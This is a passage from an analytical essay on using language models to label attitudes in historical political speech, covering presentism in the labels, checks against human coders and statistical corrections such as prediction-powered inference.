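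With five phases, the models had a Fleiss' kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of 0.33, compared with 0.09 for the students. With three phases, the students' kappa was slightly higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.23 for the models. The paper reports no overall accuracy, so the models' greater agreement in the five-phase version doesn't show that they were more accurate than the students.

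All six students and Gemini labelled China in the 1960s, when the Cultural Revolution began, as a crisis or decline. GPT-4 and Claude labelled it as growth. Celli and Spathoulas consider the students' unanimous answer wrong and call it a Eurocentric bias, because the theory and, they say, Chinese historians treat the decade as a time of growth with a new and unifying culture.

But the standard is doubtful. The description given to the coders mentioned economic and educational decline and the purging of millions, and in 1981 the Chinese Communist Party itself called the Cultural Revolution the most severe setback since the founding of the People's Republic. The coding rules may also explain the answer GPT-4 and Claude gave. In the five-phase version, a decade of crisis had to be followed by growth, and the paper gives China in the 1950s as an example of a crisis. A coder who accepted that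 example had to label the 1960s as growth. The students broke the rule against repeated crises 11 times and the models three times. The same labels could therefore show cultural bias or a failure to follow instructions, and measuring agreement can't distinguish the two.

Celli and Spathoulas also found that the students agreed more when told to start from a standard sequence of phases and change it where necessary. Their kappa rose from 0.09 to 0.26. The students had learned no more history, but they now shared a starting point. The models' kappa fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.27.

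### Would historians do better?

One reply is that researchers should use historians as coders. Historians know a period's vocabulary and disputes, and a good one would recognise the irony in Thomas Forde's slogan or see that Hopkins was quoting an objection. They are also more likely than most people to notice when a modern label doesn't fit.

Using historians as coders would probably remove many errors, but none of these coding studies did so, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The specialists in the 14-study project were political scientists reading recent texts, and they disagreed over the same passages as the other coders. Training can also lead historians to agree on a mistake. In the early twentieth century, historians who had studied under William Dunning at Columbia University largely agreed that giving Black men the vote after the American Civil War had been a disaster.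 They knew the documents well, but their agreement reflected the racial norms of their own day. W. E. B. Du Bois challenged them in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), pointing to achievements such as the public schools founded by governments that Black voters had helped elect. Most of the profession took decades to accept his view.

Historians and models may not be independent of each other either. Models are trained on a great deal of published history, so a model and a historian might agree about a speech because both learned from the same book. Besides their judgement, historians can contribute knowledge of where to find evidence that people left at the time.

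### Evidence from the period itself

An independent check requires a source whose errors are unrelated to present-day norms. Records made at the time meet this requirement, although they contain many errors of other kinds.

Recorded votes are the easiest way to check a model's labels. If a model labels speeches as for or against women's suffrage without seeing how members voted, its labels should match the 1867 division list, and the 1917 list about as well. A model that did much better on 1917 would not be measuring the same thing in both years. Votes are less useful for checking tone. They can show that an MP who praised women's purity supported women's suffrage, but not whether the praise was demeaning. Members also voted under pressure from their parties, so a vote may not reflect a member's own view.

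Replies by contemporaries are better evidence of tone. Members of the British Parliament shouted "withdraw", complained to the Speaker and answered insults in their own speeches. Speeches labelled offensive under the period standard should have drawn more of these protests than other speeches. But before 1909 the printed debates relied heavily on newspaper reports, so many interruptions are probably missing. The people insulted were often not in the chamber, and no woman could sit there until 1918, so a lack of protest doesn't prove that a remark about women was inoffensive.

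Reviews can serve the same purpose for books, and they help show which group held which norms. Southern reviewers attacked Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) as a slander on slaveholders. Martin Delany, a Black abolitionist, complained in 1853 that Stowe knew nothing about free Black Americans.

Dictionaries from the period help with interpreting single words. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary, for example, lists *wench* as a word for a young woman and also as a term of contempt. But compilers were mostly educated men, and new insults could take years to reach print.

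Letters, diaries and prefaces can show what authors thought they were doing. A letter written the week of a speech is better evidence than a memoir written thirty years later, when the author knew how things had turned out and had a reputation to protect. Even an honest letter shows only what the author meant, which may differ from what listeners heard.

The most informative test would compare these records of protests with two sets of model labels for the same speeches, one based on the norms of the time and the other on present norms. If the first set predicted the protests no better than the second, the instruction to use the norms of the time probably had little effect. Obscure debates are the best material for this test, because the outcome of a famous debate may be in the model's training data.

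## Trends in values drawn from long runs of political speech

Researchers have published several long-run trends based on model labels, mostly from parliamentary records. Kostikova and colleagues traced attitudes to migrants in German debates, and Ghafouri and colleagues did the same for Britain and the United States. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used a model to detect sexism in speeches about women's political rights. *GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) rated remarks by members of the US Congress on traits such as optimism about technology.

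| Study | Texts | Model | Human check | Main trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostikova and colleagues | 63,000 German passages, 1867–2025 | Three open models combined | 2,184 passages, chosen by decade | Anti-solidarity rises sharply after 2017 |
| Khursheed and colleagues | 6,531 House of Commons speeches, 1809–2004 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 speeches, chosen at random | Hostile sexism declines, benevolent sexism persists |
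| Ghafouri and colleagues | 118,603 British and 153,523 US statements, plotted from 1950 | Qwen3-32B | 100 statements, chosen at random | British tone is lowest in 2025, US parties move apart |
| Asirvatham and colleagues | Remarks of 250 members of Congress a year, 1880–2022 | OpenAI's GPT | Over 1,000 labelling tasks on other texts | Parties split on moral universalism in 2008 |

A model whose errors depend on the date of a speech could in principle produce any of these trends. How plausible this explanation is depends on the shape of the trend and on how well people checked the model's labels for the early decades.

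### How far back the human checks reach

The German project covers the early decades best, because the team chose passages for human labelling decade by decade. On 756 passages from the 1860s to the 1950s, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 of 0.58 on the four main labels, compared with 0.71 on the first test set, where recent passages are more common. The student assistants' scores, each measured against the consensus of the others, fell from 0.78 to 0.58. GPT-5 matched the assistants on the older passages only because their agreement fell further than its score did.

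Accuracy also varied by decade, and several models did poorly on the 1960s. Kostikova and colleagues consider the changes around 1890 to 1900 too unreliable to interpret. They leave out the 1930s and 1940s because the corpus has only 109 passages from 1933 to 1949.

In the German speeches, the models chose "none" too often, especially for 1867 to 1900, when speakers often expressed solidarity through legal and constitutional arguments. Without correction, the early parliament would look more indifferent to migrants than it was. A majority vote among three models barely helped, because all three were wrong in 67% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

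The team therefore used the human labels to correct the trend statistically. In a trial that hid about four-fifths of those labels, the correction reduced the typical error in a label's estimated share for a decade from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points. It also changed which kind of solidarity dominated. The uncorrected trend overstated appeals to common membership, while the corrected trend, like the human labels, showed more compassion. Any presentism in the student assistants' readings would remain in the corrected trend.

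Khursheed and colleagues drew their 300 speeches at random from the whole corpus, so each era's share of the sample roughly matches its share of the corpus. The sample sizes below are estimates from the published totals.

| Era | Speeches in corpus | Expected in sample | Expected in sample and on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | 252 | 12 | 2 |
| 1870–1899 | 775 | 36 | 21 |
| 1900–1918 | 1,680 | 77 | 44 |
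| 1919–1928 | 676 | 31 | 17 |
| 1929–1950 | 957 | 44 | 15 |
| After 1950 | 2,191 | 101 | 36 |

The sample has about two relevant speeches from before 1870, too few to measure the model's accuracy for the first sixty years. Even for the later eras, there are few speeches for estimating its errors on sexism, because the coders found sexism in only 66 speeches altogether.

The two coders, both social scientists, each spent about 40 hours on the sample. They disagreed on 106 of the 300 speeches, 62 times about the speaker's stance and 44 times only about the type of sexism. They settled every case by discussion. Before discussion, their kappa for whether a speech contained any sexism was 0.34. In one disputed speech from 1941, Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, announced that married women would be exempt from compulsory military service. One coder found benevolent sexism and the other found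 none. They settled on benevolent sexism, reasoning that the exclusion was sexist whatever its intention.

The paper's labels for hostile and benevolent sexism reflect a present-day standard, because the codebook takes its definitions from a psychological scale published in 1996. The labels are therefore not enough to support the paper's suggestion that open hostility became less acceptable in Parliament.

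The check on the British and American migration debates is much more limited. Ghafouri and colleagues plot their trends only from 1950 because less than a tenth of the statements are older. The two human coders agreed with a kappa of only 0.42, so no model could have agreed closely with both.

A study of speeches from the French Revolution reported accuracies between 0.677 and 0.952, so models can evidently label some features of very old speeches well.

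### GABRIEL and the record of the US Congress

Asirvatham and colleagues present GABRIEL, a free software package that sends each text to a GPT model with a standard prompt and collects the answers in a spreadsheet. A researcher describes a trait in a sentence or two, and the model rates how strongly the text expresses it, from 0 to 100. Other functions classify texts, extract facts from them, or rank them by comparing pairs.

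Asirvatham works at OpenAI, Mokski did the research while there, and the package runs on models that the company sells. OpenAI therefore has an interest in a favourable result, although other researchers can inspect and rerun the code.

For the congressional series, the team randomly selected 250 members for each year and combined each member's remarks from that year into a transcript of about 5,000 words. Scores for moral universalism, which means framing rights and moral claims as applying broadly across groups, with less weight on status or local custom, generally rise over the period. Democrats usually score higher on this trait, but the parties stay close until 2008 and then suddenly diverge. On support for intervention abroad, the parties are hard to tell apart in most years. Optimism about technology has been near its historical high in recent decades, contrary to the common view that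 enthusiasm for new technology peaked in the early industrial age.

To test how well GPT labels text in general, the team searched Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, for texts with human labels. Several filters, one of them applied by a GPT model, cut about 317,000 candidate datasets to 372, of which 338 were usable. These provided over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, each with up to 200 texts. In the median task, the best models matched the human label on 85% of the texts. Agreement ranged from about 70% to 95% in the middle half of the tasks. In a tenth of the tasks, it was around 50% or lower, which is no better than guessing when half the texts have the label.

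The test that goes back furthest uses Varieties of Democracy, a database of experts' scores for countries on features such as press freedom, for years back to 1789. GPT-5 was given only a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823. Over 21 features, its scores had an average correlation of about 0.71 with the experts'. Its scores matched the expert consensus better than individual experts' scores did on 12 features, and worse on two. The scores evidently reflect a lot of historical knowledge, but the test included no old text to interpret. The experts are also present-day readers who probably share many of the model's sources.

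Asirvatham and colleagues also looked for contamination, which occurs when a model has already seen the answers in training. GPT inferred film ratings equally well from reviews written before and after its training ended. Small models, which can't memorise much, did nearly as well as large ones. GPT also used online text to rate how willing people in each US county were to borrow money, and its ratings tracked county credit scores published only after the models' training.

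The model may also guess one trait from another, such as a speaker's views on the environment from their general politics. The proposed test is to delete everything about the environment from the speech and see whether the rating drops. The paper concludes that neither contamination nor such guessing accounts for GPT's labels.

These tests don't rule out presentism, because a model can judge an old speech by recent norms without ever having seen the correct rating. Speeches from 1880 all predate the end of training, so they can't be used to compare texts from before and after it. The team found that ratings hardly changed across 100 rewordings of the prompt, but the model's prior was the same each time. A direct test would compare GPT's ratings with human ratings of congressional remarks from the 1880s and the 2010s. For now, the main support for the early part of the series is that some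 of its curves match known events, such as a rise in talk of intervention around the First World War.

### Sudden breaks in recent years

The strongest finding in the German study concerns the past decade. The table shows the corrected share of passages about migrants with each label.

| Year | Solidarity | Anti-solidarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.4% | 15.6% |
| 2017 | 48.0% | 19.5% |
| 2018 | 42.4% | 44.1% |
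| 2020 | 31.0% | 60.7% |
| 2021 | 36.8% | 27.8% |
| 2025 | 33.6% | 39.4% |

False alarms would have to be very common to create this rise. Suppose the true share of anti-solidarity stayed at 15.6% from 2015 to 2025, and the procedure found every real case and made no false alarms in 2015. To reach 39.4% in 2025, it would have to wrongly flag 28% of the other passages (0.238 / 0.844). About 60% of its anti-solidarity labels would then be wrong. Reaching the 2020 figure would require a false-alarm rate of 53%, and 74% of the anti-solidarity labels would be wrong.

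The actual error rate is far lower. Kostikova and colleagues reread the passages that at least one of the three models, but not the student assistants, had labelled anti-solidarity. From 2015 onwards, 11% of the models' anti-solidarity labels were clear mistakes, or 23% if debatable cases are included. In many of these mistakes, the models failed to recognise whose view the speaker was expressing. For example, a model took the exclamation "What an injustice!" literally, although the speaker was mocking the right-wing AfD party for treating child benefit for foreigners' children as a scandal.

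The published counts also show that false alarms were more common before the rise. From 1990 to 2014, 28% of the anti-solidarity labels were clear mistakes. In the human-labelled sample, the models' anti-solidarity share rose from 21% before 2015 to 36% afterwards. Without the clear mistakes, it rose from 15% to 32%, so the false alarms made the rise look slightly smaller than it was. Presentism is hardly a concern here either, because the student assistants and the speakers lived at nearly the same time.

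The year-to-year changes are less certain. Kostikova and colleagues write that anti-solidarity has exceeded solidarity since 2019, but their estimates show it doing so in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025, and not from 2021 to 2024. The narrow lead in 2018 disappears if 11% of the anti-solidarity labels are removed as mistakes.

The split in Congress in 2008 is too sudden for slow changes in language to explain, and a general shift in norms would have affected both parties' scores. But the model may have exaggerated the split by rating speeches according to the speaker's party, as models did with the Austrian manifestos. It could recognise the party from, say, an attack on Barack Obama's health reform, probably most easily in recent years, which its training data covers best. A good test would be to delete the moral claims from speeches before and after 2008. If the gap between the parties remained,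 the model must have based it on something other than those claims.

Other measures date the start of polarisation differently. Votes in Congress began to diverge in the 1970s, and the parties' word choices did so in the 1990s. All three dates could be right, since members can vote and speak differently long before they disagree about to whom moral principles apply.

### Gaps between groups in the same year

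Comparing two parties in the same year removes much of the problem of changing language. If the model's error rates are the same for both parties, they can shrink the measured gap but not reverse it, as when comparing two periods.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on immigration over the past two decades. In Britain, Labour has consistently been more favourable to migrants than the Conservatives, but the two parties' tones have tended to move together. The correlation between the parties' yearly scores is 0.45 in Britain and −0.11 in the United States. Card and colleagues had already found growing polarisation in Congress with a classifier trained on human labels. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model, although both used the same collection of US speeches up to 2020.

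Comparisons between the two countries are riskier, because conventions of speech differ between countries as well as between periods. British speakers more often combined sympathy for migrants with calls for restriction, and with the second prompt, the model reclassified most of these mixed statements as anti-solidarity. A difference in average tone could therefore partly reflect how the prompt affects the classification of polite British speech.

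The assumption of equal error rates can also fail between parties. In the German sample, Qwen2.5 overestimated the share of anti-solidarity by 25 percentage points for the Left Party and 18 for the Greens, largely because it attributed the hostile views these speakers were criticising to the speakers themselves. For 2009 to 2025, the statistical correction reduced the three models' combined estimate from 13% to 2% for the Left Party and from 9% to 1% for the Greens. The AfD's corrected share was 83%. Such errors could change the ranking of parties with similar shares, but they couldn't produce the gap of about 80 points between the AfD and these two parties.

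Khursheed and colleagues report another large gap between groups, with their model finding sexism in 54% of speeches against women's political rights and 21% of those in favour. The human labels also show a gap, at 77% and 38%, so the model's mistakes didn't create it. But these figures pool speeches from two centuries, and about three-quarters of the opposing speeches come from before 1919, compared with about two-fifths of the supporting ones. If the coders and the model both flag old-fashioned speech too readily, opponents will look more sexist partly because they spoke earlier. Comparing the two sides within each era would remove this problem.

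The study did adjust for decade when comparing male and female MPs. Women supported women's political rights in 93% of their relevant speeches and men in 70%. Much of that gap reflects women's late arrival in Parliament, but after the adjustment, the odds that a speech was supportive were still about twice as high for women.

### Slow changes over a century

Errors that drift over time can much more easily produce a false gradual trend, and a gradual trend may also compare different things. In West German debates from 1949 to 1957, expressions of solidarity with migrants outnumbered expressions of anti-solidarity, at times by ten to one. Solidarity peaked during debates on laws to compensate and integrate people displaced by the war, which is good evidence from the period that the labels captured something real. But most of these debates concerned ethnic Germans who had fled or been expelled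 from Eastern Europe. Speakers were less generous to people they called *Ausländer* (foreigners), though solidarity was still more common than anti-solidarity.

The team repeated the analysis with only the words for foreigners and refugees and found the same overall trend. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because in the 1950s the word for refugees also covered many ethnic Germans. The German parliament spoke more warmly of migrants then than it does now, but that is weak evidence that it would have welcomed the migrants of 2015.

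The finding that hostile sexism declined in Britain depends more on the model's accuracy. Hostile sexism, such as calling women unfit for politics, appears in 60% of the sexist speeches from 1870 to 1899 but only 27% to 30% of those after 1929. If the true share had been 30% all along, the model would have to mislabel 30 of every 70 benevolently sexist speeches as hostile to produce the 60% figure. Half of its hostile labels from 1870 to 1899 would then be wrong.

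The check is too small to rule out an error rate that high. Judging by the published scores, the model labelled 14 of the 300 speeches hostile, 12 of them correctly. Probably only a few of those 14 date from before 1900. The model also missed more than half of the speeches that the coders found hostile. If it missed veiled hostility more often than open contempt, and later MPs veiled their hostility, the measured decline would be steeper than the real one. Some of the decline is surely real, since few modern MPs would tell the House, as Earl Percy did in 1873, that man "was ordained to rule over the woman".

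Even accurate labels may give a poor picture of opinion in the House. The share of relevant speeches supporting women's political rights rose from 54% before 1870 to 64% in 1900–1918, while support among those voting rose from 27% in 1867 to 88% in June 1917. Supporters may have spoken more often in the early years because they were the ones asking for change. Khursheed and colleagues find it paradoxical that women's suffrage took decades when 74% of relevant speeches were in favour, and infer that a minority of opponents had disproportionate influence. A simpler explanation for the early years, suggested by the 1867 vote, is that opponents were in the majority.

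The claim that British speech about migrants was at its most negative in 2025 involves both a recent change and a comparison across decades. It is fairly credible that both main parties have become more negative in recent years, but much less credible that 2025 was more negative than 1968, because that comparison assumes the model treats the indirect language of both years alike. Findings about changes in what MPs talked about, such as the 1980s peak in references to racial discrimination against migrants, are probably more reliable than findings about tone, because labelling a subject depends less on the coder's norms. One human checker accepted 89% of the subject labels in the sample.

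The long rise in moral universalism in Congress may be the least reliable of these trends, because the trait is close to a present-day ideal and the speeches go back to 1880. In 1890 the House passed a Republican bill to protect Black men's right to vote in the South, against Democratic opposition. A valid rating should put Republicans well ahead in a debate like that. Yet Asirvatham and colleagues describe Democrats as generally ahead and the parties as close until 2008. Remarks on tariffs and pensions may have outweighed those on voting rights in the yearly transcripts, or the model may have failed to detect universal principles in the language of 1890. Having historians rate only the speeches on the voting bill would help show which explanation is right.

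## Correcting model labels with a sample read by experts

A model whose errors change with the date of a speech can still be useful if researchers measure the errors in each period and subtract them. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to do this for any kind of machine prediction. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar method for labelled text, called design-based supervised learning. Both methods combine many cheap, unreliable labels with a few expensive, trustworthy ones.

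### Subtracting the average error

To estimate a share, such as the share of hostile speeches, prediction-powered inference takes four steps:

1. The model labels every text.
2. Experts label a random sample of the same texts.
3. The researcher calculates how far the model's labels differ from the experts' labels in the sample, on average.
4. The researcher subtracts that average error from the model's overall figure.

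As a formula, with N texts in total and n in the sample:

corrected share = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xⱼ) − yⱼ]

Here f(x) is the model's label for text x (1 for hostile, 0 for not hostile) and y is the expert's label. The part before the minus sign is the share of all texts that the model flagged. The part after it is the model's average error on the texts the experts read, where each false alarm counts as +1 and each missed case as −1. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

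A sample read by experts can correct the model's figures in the invented example, where 30% of speeches were hostile in both 1850 and 2000 but the model flagged 44.5% and 30.5%. Suppose experts read 300 of 10,000 speeches from 1850 and find 90 hostile. If the sample is typical, the model flagged 81 of those 90 and about a quarter of the other 210. It therefore overestimates the hostile share of the sample by 14.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from the 44.5% it flagged across all the 1850 speeches gives the correct 30%.

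The experts had already found 30% without the model, so the model is only worth using if it makes the estimate more precise. The usual measure of precision is the standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically misses because of chance in sampling. For the 300 expert labels alone, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 300), or 2.6 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the standard error of a corrected share, which depends mainly on how often the model is wrong. The model mislabelled 20.5% of the speeches from 1850 and 6.5% of those from 2000.

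| | 1850 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged by the model | 44.5% | 30.5% |
| Model's average error | 14.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Corrected share | 30% | 30% |
| Standard error, 300 expert labels alone | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Standard error, corrected share | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Expert labels needed for the same precision without a model | about 330 | about 880 |

The correction removes the false fall of 14 points. But the model's 10,000 labels for 1850 helped only as much as having experts read about 30 more speeches, while those for 2000 helped as much as nearly 600 more. The estimated change between the two years has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a real change of 4 or 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

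### Why a bad model doesn't bias the result

Suppose a useless model flags every speech. Its overall figure is 100%, its average error in the sample is 70 points, and the corrected share is still 30%. The model's errors appear in both parts of the formula and cancel out on average, so its accuracy affects only the precision of the estimate.

A bad enough model can make the estimate less precise. If the model's labels were coin flips, the standard error for 1850 would be 3.9 points, compared with 2.6 from expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the model's labels. In the 1850 example, a weight of about one half would reduce the standard error from 2.5 to 2.1 points.

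Egami and colleagues found similar results with real texts and 100 expert labels per dataset. On a dataset about toxic language, a model that was right 57% of the time misjudged the share by about 35 points. Correction removed almost all of the bias, but the typical error was still 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a dataset about misinformation, where the model was right 78% of the time, the typical error was 4.3 points with correction and 5.0 with the expert labels alone.

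Correction also makes it harder to detect real effects. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Correction brought false positives down to the intended rate, but the share of real effects that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone, without a model, often protected best against false positives. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found better results for correction, and both methods did better overall than expert labels alone. On one dataset, though, design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert labels, and the study found no explanation.

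### The Stockholm wage gap

Design-based supervised learning corrects each text separately, so researchers can use the results in a regression, for example of hostility on party and year. It gives text i the value

ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − gᵢ).

Here g is a prediction of the expert label, based on the model's label and anything else the researcher knows about the text. A second program learns to make this prediction from expert labels on other texts. In 1850 only 61% of flagged speeches were really hostile, so g for a flagged speech from that year might be 0.61 instead of 1. R is 1 if the experts read the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text entered the sample.

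If experts read 300 of 10,000 speeches, π is 0.03, so the formula multiplies each expert correction by about 33 to represent the speeches that no expert read. A single speech can therefore get an absurd value, such as −20. The average over all speeches is still sound because R/π equals 1 on average, so g cancels out and leaves y.

Johansen and colleagues tried the method on a case with a known answer, the gap between men's and women's incomes in Stockholm in 1920. A register gives the income and sex of 3,271 taxpayers. The researchers pretended not to know anyone's sex and had a simple program guess it from first names. The program was right 81% of the time. It rarely labelled men as women, but it labelled about a third of the women as men. This lowered the average income of the people labelled as men and made the gap look smaller. To correct the estimate, the researchers used the true sex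 of 326 people chosen at random.

| | Gap in log income | 95% interval | Women's typical income as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sex of everyone | −0.822 | −0.871 to −0.774 | 44% |
| Program's guesses, uncorrected | −0.713 | −0.767 to −0.658 | 49% |
| True sex of the 326 alone | −0.760 | −0.908 to −0.612 | 47% |
| Program's guesses, corrected | −0.814 | −0.909 to −0.719 | 44% |

The corrected interval is 36% narrower than the one from the 326 people alone. The corrected estimate came within 0.008 of the truth partly by luck, since its standard error was 0.048.

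The uncorrected interval is narrow and doesn't contain the true gap. This is a common danger with machine-made labels. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI*, warns economic historians that the usual standard errors may not reflect this bias, and that changing the prompt or model can reverse the direction of a result.

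The Stockholm test shows that the arithmetic works when the reference labels are right. In that test, the correct label for each taxpayer's sex came from a register, but there is no comparable record of whether a speech was hostile.

### Sampling within each period

The correction requires no assumptions about the model, but the researcher must draw the sample so that every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

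Suppose a team working on 1850 saves time by having experts check only speeches that the model flagged as hostile. About 39% of those turn out not to be hostile. If the team subtracts 39 points from the model's estimate of 44.5%, it gets about 5%, a sixth of the true share. Weighting the sample properly would raise the figure to 27%, but weighting can't recover the hostile speeches that the model missed, because they had no chance of selection. The team may sample flagged speeches at a higher rate than others, as long as it also samples some of the others and uses the true selection probabilities in the calculation. The selection probabilities for a convenience sample, such as speeches from a published anthology, are unknown, so the team can't use one for the correction.

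A study of change also needs a separate correction for each period. If a team draws equal samples from 1850 and 2000 and pools them, the model's average error is 7.5 points. Subtracting 7.5 from both years' estimates gives the right overall average, but the false fall of 14 points remains. An expert sample drawn only from recent speeches would be even worse for 1850, because it would show almost no error to correct.

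Design-based supervised learning can estimate a trend from one random sample of the whole corpus, but that sample usually contains few early texts. In the study of sexism in the House of Commons, only about 12 of the 300 sampled speeches were from before 1870. With the error rates invented for 1850, 12 speeches would give a standard error of about 13 points. Kostikova and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling decade by decade.

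### When the experts misjudge the past

Both methods treat the expert labels as correct. Suppose present-day norms also influence the experts who read the speeches of 1850, and they wrongly flag 10% of the speeches that were not hostile. Those speeches are 70% of the total, so the experts report 37% hostile speeches instead of the true 30%. The model flagged 44.5%, only 7.5 points more than the experts, so the correction lowers its estimate only to 37%.

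If the experts make no such mistake about 2000, hostility appears to fall from 37% to 30%, because the correction moves the estimates to the experts' standard, whatever that standard is. With 300 expert labels for each year, a fall of that size would normally be statistically significant, although hostility didn't change. The result can even look more precise than it would with accurate experts. If the model also flagged every speech that the experts wrongly flagged, it seems more accurate than it is, and the standard error for 1850 falls from 2.5 to 2.1 points.

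Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, confirmed this in simulations where two coders tended to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Combining the coders' labels by majority vote before the correction didn't help. In all three scenarios, the 95% intervals didn't contain the true effect in any of 1,000 runs.

Chew and Williams add a more reliable reader, called an adjudicator. Two coders label the sample, and the adjudicator then decides most of the texts they disagreed on and a random share of those they agreed on. One correction uses the adjudicator's labels to adjust the coders' labels, and a second uses the result to adjust the model's. When the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone. Checking texts the coders agreed on gives the adjudicator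 a chance to catch presentist labels that both coders gave. But Chew and Williams say the corrected result can only be as valid as the adjudicator's rules and judgement.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method that needs no expert labels. It combines the labels of three or more models and infers each model's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The method assumes that, among texts with the same true label and similar measured features, one model's mistakes are unrelated to another's. The features can account for some causes of error that the models share, such as archaic prose.

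The problem is harder when the models share a norm. If three models all judge speeches by today's standard and their other mistakes are unrelated, the method recovers the label under today's standard as the "true label". Egami and Shin provide statistical tests of their assumption, but models like these could pass them. The method is promising for topics that would be expensive for experts to code, but it is a poor choice for measuring the norms of 1850 unless some labels come from readers or models that don't share present-day norms.

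### Tasks that have an answer to check

Correction requires an answer that an expert can establish for at least some cases. Johansen and colleagues sort the uses of machine learning in economic history into three types accordingly:

- *Replacing human annotators.* The source exists and an expert could read it, given enough time. Correction is always possible.
- *Filling in missing data.* Nobody can look up the answer because the record is lost or never existed. Correction is possible only if similar cases with known answers are a reliable guide to the missing ones.
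- *Creating new measures.* The score doesn't correspond to anything an expert could read off the source. Correction is impossible.

A model that labels speeches as hostile is replacing human annotators, so researchers can correct its labels using a sample read by experts, as long as the codebook determines the correct label. If a speech still has more than one defensible label, researchers should also report bounds on the estimate.

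Filling in missing data is riskier. Economic historians have used the link between occupations and wages in the 1950 US census to estimate incomes in years when the census recorded only occupations. The estimates are sound only if the link was the same in those years. A political scientist who used the speeches of male MPs in 1867 to infer what women thought about the vote would need a much less believable assumption. Having experts read more of the men's speeches wouldn't make the assumption more believable.

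One of the new measures scores a patent as innovative if its text resembles later patents more than earlier ones. No expert can check this score by reading the patent. Johansen and colleagues recommend comparing a new measure with several established ones, such as patent citations, and confirming that it isn't affected by irrelevant features like length or writing style.

They also put some continuous scores for sentiment and political stance in this group. That seems too pessimistic for ratings like those of Asirvatham and colleagues, because a historian can read a transcript from 1890 and rate its moral universalism from 0 to 100, as GPT did. The codebook would have to define what a 40 or a 70 means, which a one- or two-sentence description doesn't do.

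### Preparing the experts

Johansen and colleagues want researchers to do source criticism before any labelling, asking who produced the text, for whom and why, how it reached its present form, what is missing, and whether other sources agree. In the older House of Commons debates, for example, a speech may sound mild because of how a newspaper reporter wrote it up. The coders need this background too, and the published study should describe it along with the coders' training and the full codebook.

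Experts may also use evidence the model never received, as the researchers did with Matthew Hopkins's pamphlet. The correction treats the model's lack of context as another source of error.

Source criticism helps experts work out what a speaker meant, but they also need to know whose norms to apply. Halterman and Keith suggest two tests of whether a codebook is complete. It should cover everything that specialists consider relevant to the label, and two experts who have only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. Experts could agree because they share today's norms, so specialists should also check that the codebook names the period and group whose norms apply.

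A few rules follow for the sample itself:

- Record each text's chance of selection when drawing the sample, since it is often impossible to reconstruct later.
- Start with a small pilot in each period, estimate how much the model's errors vary, and then add labels until the estimate is precise enough. Published studies often use 500 to 3,000 expert labels, and Johansen and colleagues pass on a warning against using fewer than 200 with complex data.
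- Spend more of the experts' time on periods where the model does badly. In the invented example, matching the precision that 300 labels gave for 2000 would take about 860 labels for 1850.
- Don't use the same expert labels to train the model and to estimate its errors, because the model will look more accurate than it is.

Johansen and colleagues consider a few hundred to a few thousand labels little work. That may be true for names or occupations, but labeling attitudes takes longer. The two coders in the study of parliamentary sexism each needed about 40 hours for 300 speeches. At that pace, 860 speeches would take each coder about 115 hours.

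It would be worth spending some of that effort on having the experts label each sampled speech twice, once by the norms of a named group at the time and once by today's. The model labels the corpus only once, and the researcher corrects its figure separately with each set of expert labels. Suppose the 7% of 1850 speeches that the experts wrongly flagged offend only by today's norms. The corrected share would then stay at 30% under the period standard and fall from 37% to 30% under the present one. The difference between the two results would show how much of the apparent decline in hostility depends on judging 1850 by today's norms.

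## Models told or trained to take a past point of view

A sample labelled by experts can correct a model's labels only to the experts' own standard, which may be modern. Some researchers have instead tried to change the model's point of view. They can prompt a modern model to answer as someone would have in 1867, fine-tune it (train it further) on text from the period, or build a *period model*, trained only on text written before a chosen date. Most tests of these methods measure how well models write like people of the past, so they are only indirect evidence about labelling.

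### Prompting and fine-tuning

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* tested the two methods that need fewer resources on prose from 1905 to 1914. The researchers gave GPT-4o a paragraph from a book, told it the book's date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then used a separate program, trained to guess when American prose was published, to date the continuations. Its guesses clustered in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one didn't help.

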